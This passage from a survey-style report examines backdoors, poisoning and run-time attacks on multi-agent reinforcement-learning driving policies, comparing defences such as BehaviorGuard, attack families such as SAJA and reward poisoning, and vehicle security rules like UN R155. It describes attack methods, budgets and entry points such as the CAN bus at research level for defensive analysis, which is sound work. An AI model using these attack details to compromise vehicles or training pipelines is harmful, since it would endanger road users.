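Suppose car A accelerates, holds speed and brakes with average probabilities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, each with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the probabilities change to 0.5, 0.45 and 0.05, the drift is about 0.19. If a backdoor makes A certain to accelerate, the drift is ½ × (9 + 6.25 + 0.25) = 7.75.

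The program scores a whole run using its average drift and the share of steps with a rare drift value. It expresses each as a number of standard deviations from its average in clean runs, adds the two and divides by √2. It flags the run as suspicious if the score is higher than those of 95% of clean runs. For teams, the program combines the scores of all agents. In competitive games it also tracks how abruptly the drift changes, which raised detection accuracy considerably.

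BehaviorGuard can also intervene while the policy runs. If the drift stays above its own 95% level for five steps in a row, BehaviorGuard replaces each following action with probability one half until the drift subsides. The replacement is the most common action at the same step number in clean runs. In a cooperative team, it can intervene for every agent, because one compromised agent may already have misled the others.

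The table shows win rates in percent for teams under MARNet's attack. Plain retraining means training the policy further in the same environment without searching for a trigger.

| Defence | QMIX, no trigger | QMIX, trigger | COMA, no trigger | COMA, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.1 | 21.9 | 95.1 | 35.7 |
| Plain retraining | 98.6 | 82.6 | 95.7 | 82.3 |
| BIRD | 93.5 | 95.1 | 91.2 | 93.6 |
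| SHINE | 98.7 | 98.6 | 95.8 | 88.1 |
| BehaviorGuard | 98.5 | 96.9 | 95.3 | 94.2 |

BehaviorGuard restored almost all of the lost performance in both teams, though SHINE did slightly better with QMIX. BehaviorGuard had a larger advantage against a cooperative attack modelled on BLAST, recovering 95% of the lost performance, compared with 84% for SHINE and 82% for BIRD. BIRD's result looks surprisingly good, given that it detected only two of nine BLAST policies. Retraining may have weakened the backdoor even where BIRD had not found the real trigger, or the imitation may have been easier to defend against than BLAST itself.

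In single-agent tests, preparing the method and running 1,000 episodes took 35 minutes, compared with 1.3 hours for BIRD and 6.8 hours for SHINE. Almost 14 of the 35 minutes would have been needed even without a defence.

### Where do the clean runs come from?

*BehaviorGuard* assumes the defender has only the finished policy, which may contain a backdoor, and cannot retrain it. But the method's averages and thresholds come from clean runs. If those runs require a clean policy for the same task, the defender could use that policy instead.

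Alternatively, the defender could record the suspect policy itself while no trigger is present. This could still reveal when a backdoor becomes active, because the actions then change. But it would make the drift score less useful for judging whether a policy has a backdoor at all. According to the paper, a backdoor leaves traces in the action probabilities even without the trigger, and those traces would be part of the behaviour recorded as normal.

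Two other defences rely more explicitly on normal runs. *TMT* (2026), a detector for robots that follow spoken or written instructions, needs trusted runs without a trigger and access to the network's internal activity, but no clean policy for comparison. *PolicyGuard* (2026) learns the patterns of normal episodes, and its predictions become less certain when a backdoor is active. It checks each step during the episode, as a defence in a moving car would have to do.

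A developer can easily confirm that a recording contains no trigger if the trigger is a pixel patch, but this is harder if it is a plausible speed and distance. A thousand hours of recorded traffic might contain such a trigger several times, and training on them would then teach the detector that the response to it is normal. A rare trigger would have little effect on the averages, but nobody would know how rare it was.

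### Do the replacement actions suit traffic?

The drift score uses the same averages in every situation. In the example, if a child runs into the road and A is certain to brake, the drift is ½ × (4 + 6.25 + 20.25) = 15.25, twice the value for the malicious acceleration. After five such steps, BehaviorGuard could start replacing A's emergency braking. Comparing each action with clean behaviour in similar situations would avoid this but would require far more data.

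The replacement actions are a greater problem. An Atari game starts in much the same way each time, so the usual action at step 40 may be reasonable in most games. In traffic, a car could be on an empty ramp or beside a lorry at step 40. If most clean runs had an open gap at that step, the replacement would be "accelerate", even when another car is in the gap.

The program decides separately for each agent in a team whether to replace its action. With two cars, there is a 50% chance at each step that it replaces only one car's action. If car A usually goes and car B usually yields, but this time B has gone first, replacing only A's action with its usual one would send both cars into the same gap.

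The five-step delay also matters, because at ten steps per second it lasts half a second, and the program then replaces only half of the actions on average. In the crash attack in *Stop-and-Go*, the collision came one second after the trigger. A driving version would need a safer response than a typical action, such as a separate controller that considers the current gap. The paper itself lists the need to recalibrate in new conditions as a limitation, and leaves attackers who deliberately keep the drift low to later work.

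### Which defences have faced driving agents?

*BehaviorGuard* compares its method with BIRD, SHINE and others on Atari games, two-player contests and cooperative teams, but not on driving. The defences tested on driving are simpler: the two detectors in *Stop-and-Go*, smoothing and limited updates for the poisoned logs, and the aggregation rules for federated training. In the two backdoor studies only one car was learning, and the federated vehicles trained in separate simulations. No published experiment seems to have planted a backdoor in driving agents that learned together on the same road, so nobody knows whether BLAST's effect on teammates carries over to driving.

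An independent emergency brake could stop some of these attacks without detecting the backdoor. In the simulated crash, the car was 1.2 seconds from impact when the backdoor became active. Braking at 0.72 metres per second squared would have been enough if the car ahead had held its speed, and a clean controller braked four times as hard. A separate system that measured only the gap and the closing speed could also have braked, whatever the policy's network had learned. It would not help against a backdoor that makes a car brake for no reason, and it would probably react too late to a sudden turn into the next lane.

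## How do the attacks compare when tested together and carried onto real vehicles?

Few studies have tested several kinds of attack on the same agents, and most of those used games. They also set a separate budget for each attack. Their results show that a team can withstand one attack and collapse under another, but they don't establish which attack is the most dangerous.

### Three attacks on one team

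Guo, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, attacked StarCraft teams in three ways. The observation test used the gradient-sign method to shift the agents' inputs by up to 0.05 during play. The reward test reversed the sign of the highest 10% of rewards in every training episode. Their "action" test replaced one trained agent with a "traitor" that had learned to make its own side lose. This last attack resembles AMI more than action poisoning, because the other agents had finished learning.

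The table shows win rates in percent over 32 games.

| Team | Algorithm | No attack | Observations | Rewards | Traitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 units | QMIX | 96.9 | 9.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 5 units | MAPPO | 100.0 | 65.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 11 units | QMIX | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.3 |
| 11 units | MAPPO | 100.0 | 31.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The paper's text puts both algorithms below 15% in the observation test, but its own figures for MAPPO are 66% and 31%.

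The reward and traitor tests did the most harm, but they also let the attacker change a lot. In the traitor test, the attacker had complete control of one agent, a fifth of the smaller team. Reversing 10% of rewards is a larger change than it sounds, because the attacker picks the highest ones. If nine steps of a drive earn 1 each and arriving earns 10, reversing the arrival reward turns a total of 19 into −1. The StarCraft agents earned their largest rewards by damaging the enemy, so reversing those rewards taught them not to, and they killed almost no enemy units.

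The traitor did more harm than a missing agent would have. Guo, Chen and colleagues point out that ten of these units alone almost always beat eleven, but ten units and a traitor nearly always lost.

### Changing observations and actions together

Liu and Lai's theory shows that an attacker who controls two channels during training can succeed where either channel alone fails. Guo, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *SAJA*, tried a combination at run time, on simulated teams of three or six agents chasing prey. Their white-box attack first finds a false observation that misleads the policy, then shifts the action that the policy chooses in response:

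executed action = μ(s + δₛ) + δₐ,

where μ is the policy, s the true observation, and δₛ and δₐ are the two changes. Each number in the observation can change by up to 0.02 and each number in the action by up to 0.05. Suppose a car would normally accelerate at 0.30. If the false observation raises its choice to 0.38, the attacker can add another 0.05, and the car accelerates at 0.43.

The attack most affected a three-agent team trained with FACMAC, an algorithm with one central critic. With all three agents under attack, the average rewards were as follows.

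| Attack | Random changes | Gradient-based changes |
|---|---|---|
| Observations only | 180.6 | 189.2 |
| Actions only | 191.0 | 179.3 |
| Both | 177.2 | 175.4 (SAJA) |

Without an attack the team earned 194.7, so SAJA cut its reward by 9.9%. SAJA's lead over random changes to both channels was under two points, and rewards varied so much between episodes that chance could explain that gap, even with 2,500 episodes per condition. In ten of 12 settings with undefended teams, SAJA did more harm than both of its single-channel versions. But random changes to observations did more harm than gradient-based ones in all 12, so the observation-only version was a weak baseline.

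SAJA also did well against defences designed for a single channel. It cut the reward of an undefended MADDPG team by 5.4% and the rewards of three defended teams by 6.6% to 7.0%. The paper suggests that better training gives the attacker more accurate gradients to exploit. One defended team still scored higher under attack than the undefended team, and another scored the same.

Guo, Liu and Zhou add the observation and action budgets together to argue that a joint attack is stealthier. They report that changes of 0.03 to each channel, a total of 0.06, did about as much harm as a change of 0.08 to actions alone. Adding the budgets assumes that a unit of observation and a unit of action are equally noticeable, and the result depends on how one measures them. In the standard tests, the largest change allowed to any single number is 0.05 for actions and 0.02 for observations, so the action budget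 is 2.5 times the observation budget by that measure. But each agent in the smaller team observes 16 numbers and outputs two. The observation budget is therefore larger when measured as a straight-line distance, at 0.02 × √16 = 0.08 against 0.05 × √2, or about 0.07.

### A racing car with five steering positions

A small driving test seems to show that attacks on actions are more effective than attacks on observations. In the 2024 symposium poster *Robustness of RL-Based Autonomous Driving to Adversarial Inputs*, He and Mori attacked one Q-learning driver in the racing simulator TORCS. Shifting its sensor readings by 0.1 or 0.3 almost never succeeded. Replacing its chosen steering action with a neighbouring one succeeded in about 60% or 78% of 50 runs, depending on how readily the attack switched on.

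The driver could choose only five steering values: −0.5, −0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.5. A false sensor reading has no effect unless it makes the policy pick a different value, but swapping the chosen value for a neighbouring one always changes the steering by 0.1 or 0.4. The action attacker was therefore guaranteed to change the steering, which the sensor attacker hardly ever did. The sensor attacker also used preset errors rather than calculating them from the policy. A car with continuous steering might react to both attacks, but He and Mori leave that case to future work.

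The two attackers also had different access to the model. In the longer version of the paper, *Robustness of Reinforcement-Learning-Based Autonomous Driving to Adversarial Inputs*, the sensor attacker is an insider who maintains the model, knows its parameters and plants code that alters its inputs. The action attacker knows only the type of model but can read its inputs and overwrite its outputs. He, Zhao and Mori consider the sensor attack realistic and the action attack mainly theoretical. The experiment used a single car on the track, so it did not test how either error would spread to neighbouring vehicles.

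### Does resistance to one attack carry over to another?

The largest comparison so far is *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, with 82,620 experiments on robot hands, drone swarms, voltage control and traffic signals in SUMO. It found that a policy's resistance to false observations poorly predicted its resistance to altered actions or a changed environment. The paper calls these kinds of resistance uncorrelated, but its statistical test shows only that correlations are weaker between types of disturbance than within them. Resistance to small changes affecting every agent also poorly predicted resistance to a large change affecting one agent.

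MADDPG coped better than MAPPO with altered actions but worse with false observations. The paper attributes MADDPG's advantage on altered actions to the noise it adds to its actions throughout training, which gets its agents used to imperfect execution. A developer who tested a fleet only against false observations could therefore choose MAPPO, even though it handles altered actions worse.

The study used a value of 0.1 for both kinds of disturbance when it affected all agents, but the number meant different things. For observations, it was the largest permitted change. For actions, it was the attacker's share in a mixture,

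0.1 × attacker's policy + 0.9 × original policy,

so roughly one action in ten came from the attacker and could be as extreme as the attacker liked.

*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is a shared benchmark of more than 60 tasks in which researchers can disturb observations, rewards, actions or the environment. Researchers could use it to test every attack on the same agents with the same software, though its multi-agent tasks involve jointed robots, not cars. They would still have to decide how large a disturbance of one kind matches a given disturbance of another.

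### Comparing attacks by what they require

The attack budgets can't be converted into a common unit. Suppose car A makes ten decisions per second. An error of 0.1 in its observed gap might correspond to 10 metres, yet leave its action unchanged. If an attacker swaps one action, so that the car accelerates at 2 metres per second squared instead of braking at 4, then after a tenth of a second it is moving 0.6 metres per second faster than it should be. Altering one reward has no immediate effect on any car, but it slightly changes a policy that may control thousands of them.

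A fairer comparison would fix the amount of harm and measure what each attacker needs to cause it. The baseline has to be the team's failure rate without an attack, because cooperative agents also fail to coordinate when nobody interferes. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026), in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, count a run as a failure if its reward falls below a threshold taken from the team's normal results. Setting the threshold at a fixed percentile of those results makes failure rates comparable between tasks with different reward scales. For driving, researchers should count collisions separately from reward.

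Suppose a team normally fails in 5% of merges and each attacker has to raise this to 30%. An observation attacker does this by altering three steps in every merge, and an action poisoner by swapping 2,000 actions during training. If the damage from training lasts, then after 667 merges the observation attacker has made more changes than the action poisoner. Which attack needs fewer changes therefore depends on how long the policy stays in use.

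The table applies four criteria to the main attack families.

| Attack | Access needed | Steps altered | Duration of harm | Traces left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation attack | Sensor data or messages | A few or all steps of each drive | Mostly while it continues | Readings that conflict with other evidence |
| Actuation attack | Commands inside the car | A few or all steps of each drive | Mostly while it continues | Chosen and executed actions differ |
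| Adversarial vehicle | A car, and usually a simulator to practise in | None of the victim's | While it is nearby | Its driving is visible |
| Action poisoning | Actions in the training software | From a shrinking share to a constant one | Until retraining corrects it | Chosen and executed actions differ, if both are on record |
| Reward poisoning | Reward signal or scoring program | From a shrinking share to a constant one | Until retraining corrects it | Recalculated rewards differ |
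| Backdoor in stored data | Driving logs or their labels | A share of the records | Dormant until triggered, then brief or lasting | Altered records |
| Corrupted shared updates | One or more vehicles in the training scheme | Some or all training rounds | Until retraining corrects it | Unusual gradients |

Improving an attack on one of these criteria can make it worse on another. In their backdoor attack on driving logs, Chen and colleagues poisoned between 10% and 40% of the data. Poisoning a larger share made the car drive worse when the trigger was absent, so the attack was easier to notice.

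How visible an attack is also depends on what the developer checks. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes reward attacks as stealthier than changes to observations or actions. But a developer who recalculates every reward and doesn't store executed actions would find reward attacks easier to detect than changes to actions.

### Getting into a car or a training system

Inside most cars, control units exchange measurements and commands over a shared network called the CAN bus. According to *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* (ud din and Ahmed, 2026), the bus has no built-in check on who sent a message, because such checks use computing power and bandwidth. Researchers have reached it remotely through entertainment and diagnostic systems, and thieves have used cheap devices to send false messages on it. An attacker with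 this access could attempt an actuation attack or falsify readings before they reach the policy.

Manufacturers can make this harder by separating critical units from the entertainment system, accepting only signed software, and adding an authentication code to important messages. The code lets receivers detect messages from an unauthorised device on the network, but not from a genuine control unit that an attacker has taken over, because that unit holds the key.

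These protections do nothing against action or reward poisoning, which take place in the developer's training software. Developers can guard against these attacks by restricting access, recording every change to the simulator and the scoring code, and using checksums to detect whether a file has changed since they approved it. A checksum can't show whether the file was correct when it was approved. If an outside company had already altered the labels in a driving log, as Chen and colleagues assume, the poisoned log would pass the check.

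An adversarial vehicle needs no access to either system, and ordinary computer security can't keep it off the road.

### A signed message can be false

Digital signatures protect the messages between vehicles. Suppose car B reports that it is braking at 4 metres per second squared. B signs the message with a secret key, and car A checks the signature using the public key in B's certificate. The check fails if someone changes the 4 to 0 in transit, but it succeeds if an attacker controls B's computer, because B then signs the false 0 itself. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) includes this insider, a vehicle with valid credentials whose false messages pass verification, in its list of attackers.

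Signatures also don't ensure that messages arrive. *SafeCoop* covers attackers who block messages, delay them or resend old ones. A signed timestamp lets A reject a message that is five seconds old, but it doesn't help if jamming blocks the message.

Misbehaviour detection checks whether a message is plausible, which signatures do not. If B claims to be driving at 20 metres per second but its reported positions are only half a metre apart every tenth of a second, it is either moving at 5 metres per second or giving false positions. If B's false numbers are consistent, they pass this test, and A has to compare the message with its own sensors or with other cars' reports. Like voting over groups of messages, this comparison fails when no other car can see what B is reporting.

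Errors can also pass from one part of the system to the next. *Security in Collaborative Driving* (2026), a survey from the University of California, San Diego, divides collaborative driving systems into three layers: perception, communication, and planning and control. According to the survey, one compromised component can affect several vehicles at once, and security across these layers and real-world validation remain open problems.

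### What the rules require

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) makes cybersecurity a condition for approving a new type of vehicle. By mid-2023, 58 countries and other parties to the underlying UN agreement applied it, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2023), a site that tracks vehicle regulations. The manufacturer needs a certified cybersecurity management system, and the certificate lasts at most three years. The manufacturer must assess the risks to each vehicle type, including those from suppliers and from interactions with external systems. It must also keep monitoring vehicles after they are sold, and log data that help investigators analyse attacks. The approval authority checks the documents and tests a vehicle, concentrating on the risks rated high in the assessment.

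The regulation's development phase covers the whole period before approval, so a risk assessment could reasonably include the training of a driving policy. The duty to manage supplier risks could extend to a company that labels driving logs. But testing one finished vehicle is unlikely to reveal a backdoor that is triggered only when two other cars pass at the same moment. Approval also applies to one vehicle type at a time, but some failures of cooperative driving appear only when different types meet.

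An annex to UN Regulation 155 lists threats that every manufacturer must consider. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2022) summarises an official workshop, which concluded that the annex should not become a checklist and that the regulation had its main effect through the risk assessments.

The standard ISO/SAE 21434 describes how to manage such risks from a vehicle's concept to its decommissioning. The UK Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating* notes that the regulation's requirements map closely onto ISO/SAE 21434. The standard prescribes no particular technology (SAE International, *Road Vehicles*, 2021), so it doesn't require manufacturers to compare chosen actions with executed ones, for example.

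Risk assessments under the standard combine the possible damage with the feasibility of the attack, which depends on factors such as the time, equipment, opportunity and inside knowledge the attacker needs. In a simulation of conventional lane keeping, ud din and Ahmed compared an attack that requires confidential design data with one that uses only recorded network traffic. Both did similar damage, but the second needed so much less inside knowledge that the feasibility rating rose from low to high. Black-box attacks on learned policies could change a manufacturer's risk ratings in the same way.

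The same study found that the usual risk calculation ignores how easily a car's monitors detect an attack. The traffic-based attack set off alarms less than 2.4% of the time, while conventional attacks set them off 66% to 100% of the time. Yet the traffic-based attack and four of the conventional ones received the same maximum risk score. ud din and Ahmed propose adding measured detection rates to the calculation. This would also suit attacks on learned policies, provided that the tests include attackers who know the detector.

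### Attacks outside the simulator

*Cyber resilience of connected and autonomous transportation systems (Phase I)* (Noruzoliaee and Nazari, 2025), a survey with US government funding, begins with a list of documented cases. Researchers have taken remote control of steering and brakes through the CAN bus and made self-driving systems detect objects that weren't there. False satellite signals have misdirected vehicles, and intruders have changed the timing of traffic lights. False positions and invented vehicles have made navigation apps such as Google Maps and Waze report nonexistent congestion and reroute drivers. Noruzoliaee and Nazari call all of these cases incidents, although some are research demonstrations.

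The survey describes none of these cases as an attack on vehicles that learned to drive together. This is weak evidence of safety, because few such policies have been used outside simulators and attackers have had few targets. An attack could also go unrecognised. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) notes that companies in the United States must report certain crashes involving automated driving, but a crash caused by a poisoned policy could look just like one caused by poor training. Investigators would probably need the developer's training records as well as the data from the car to tell them apart.
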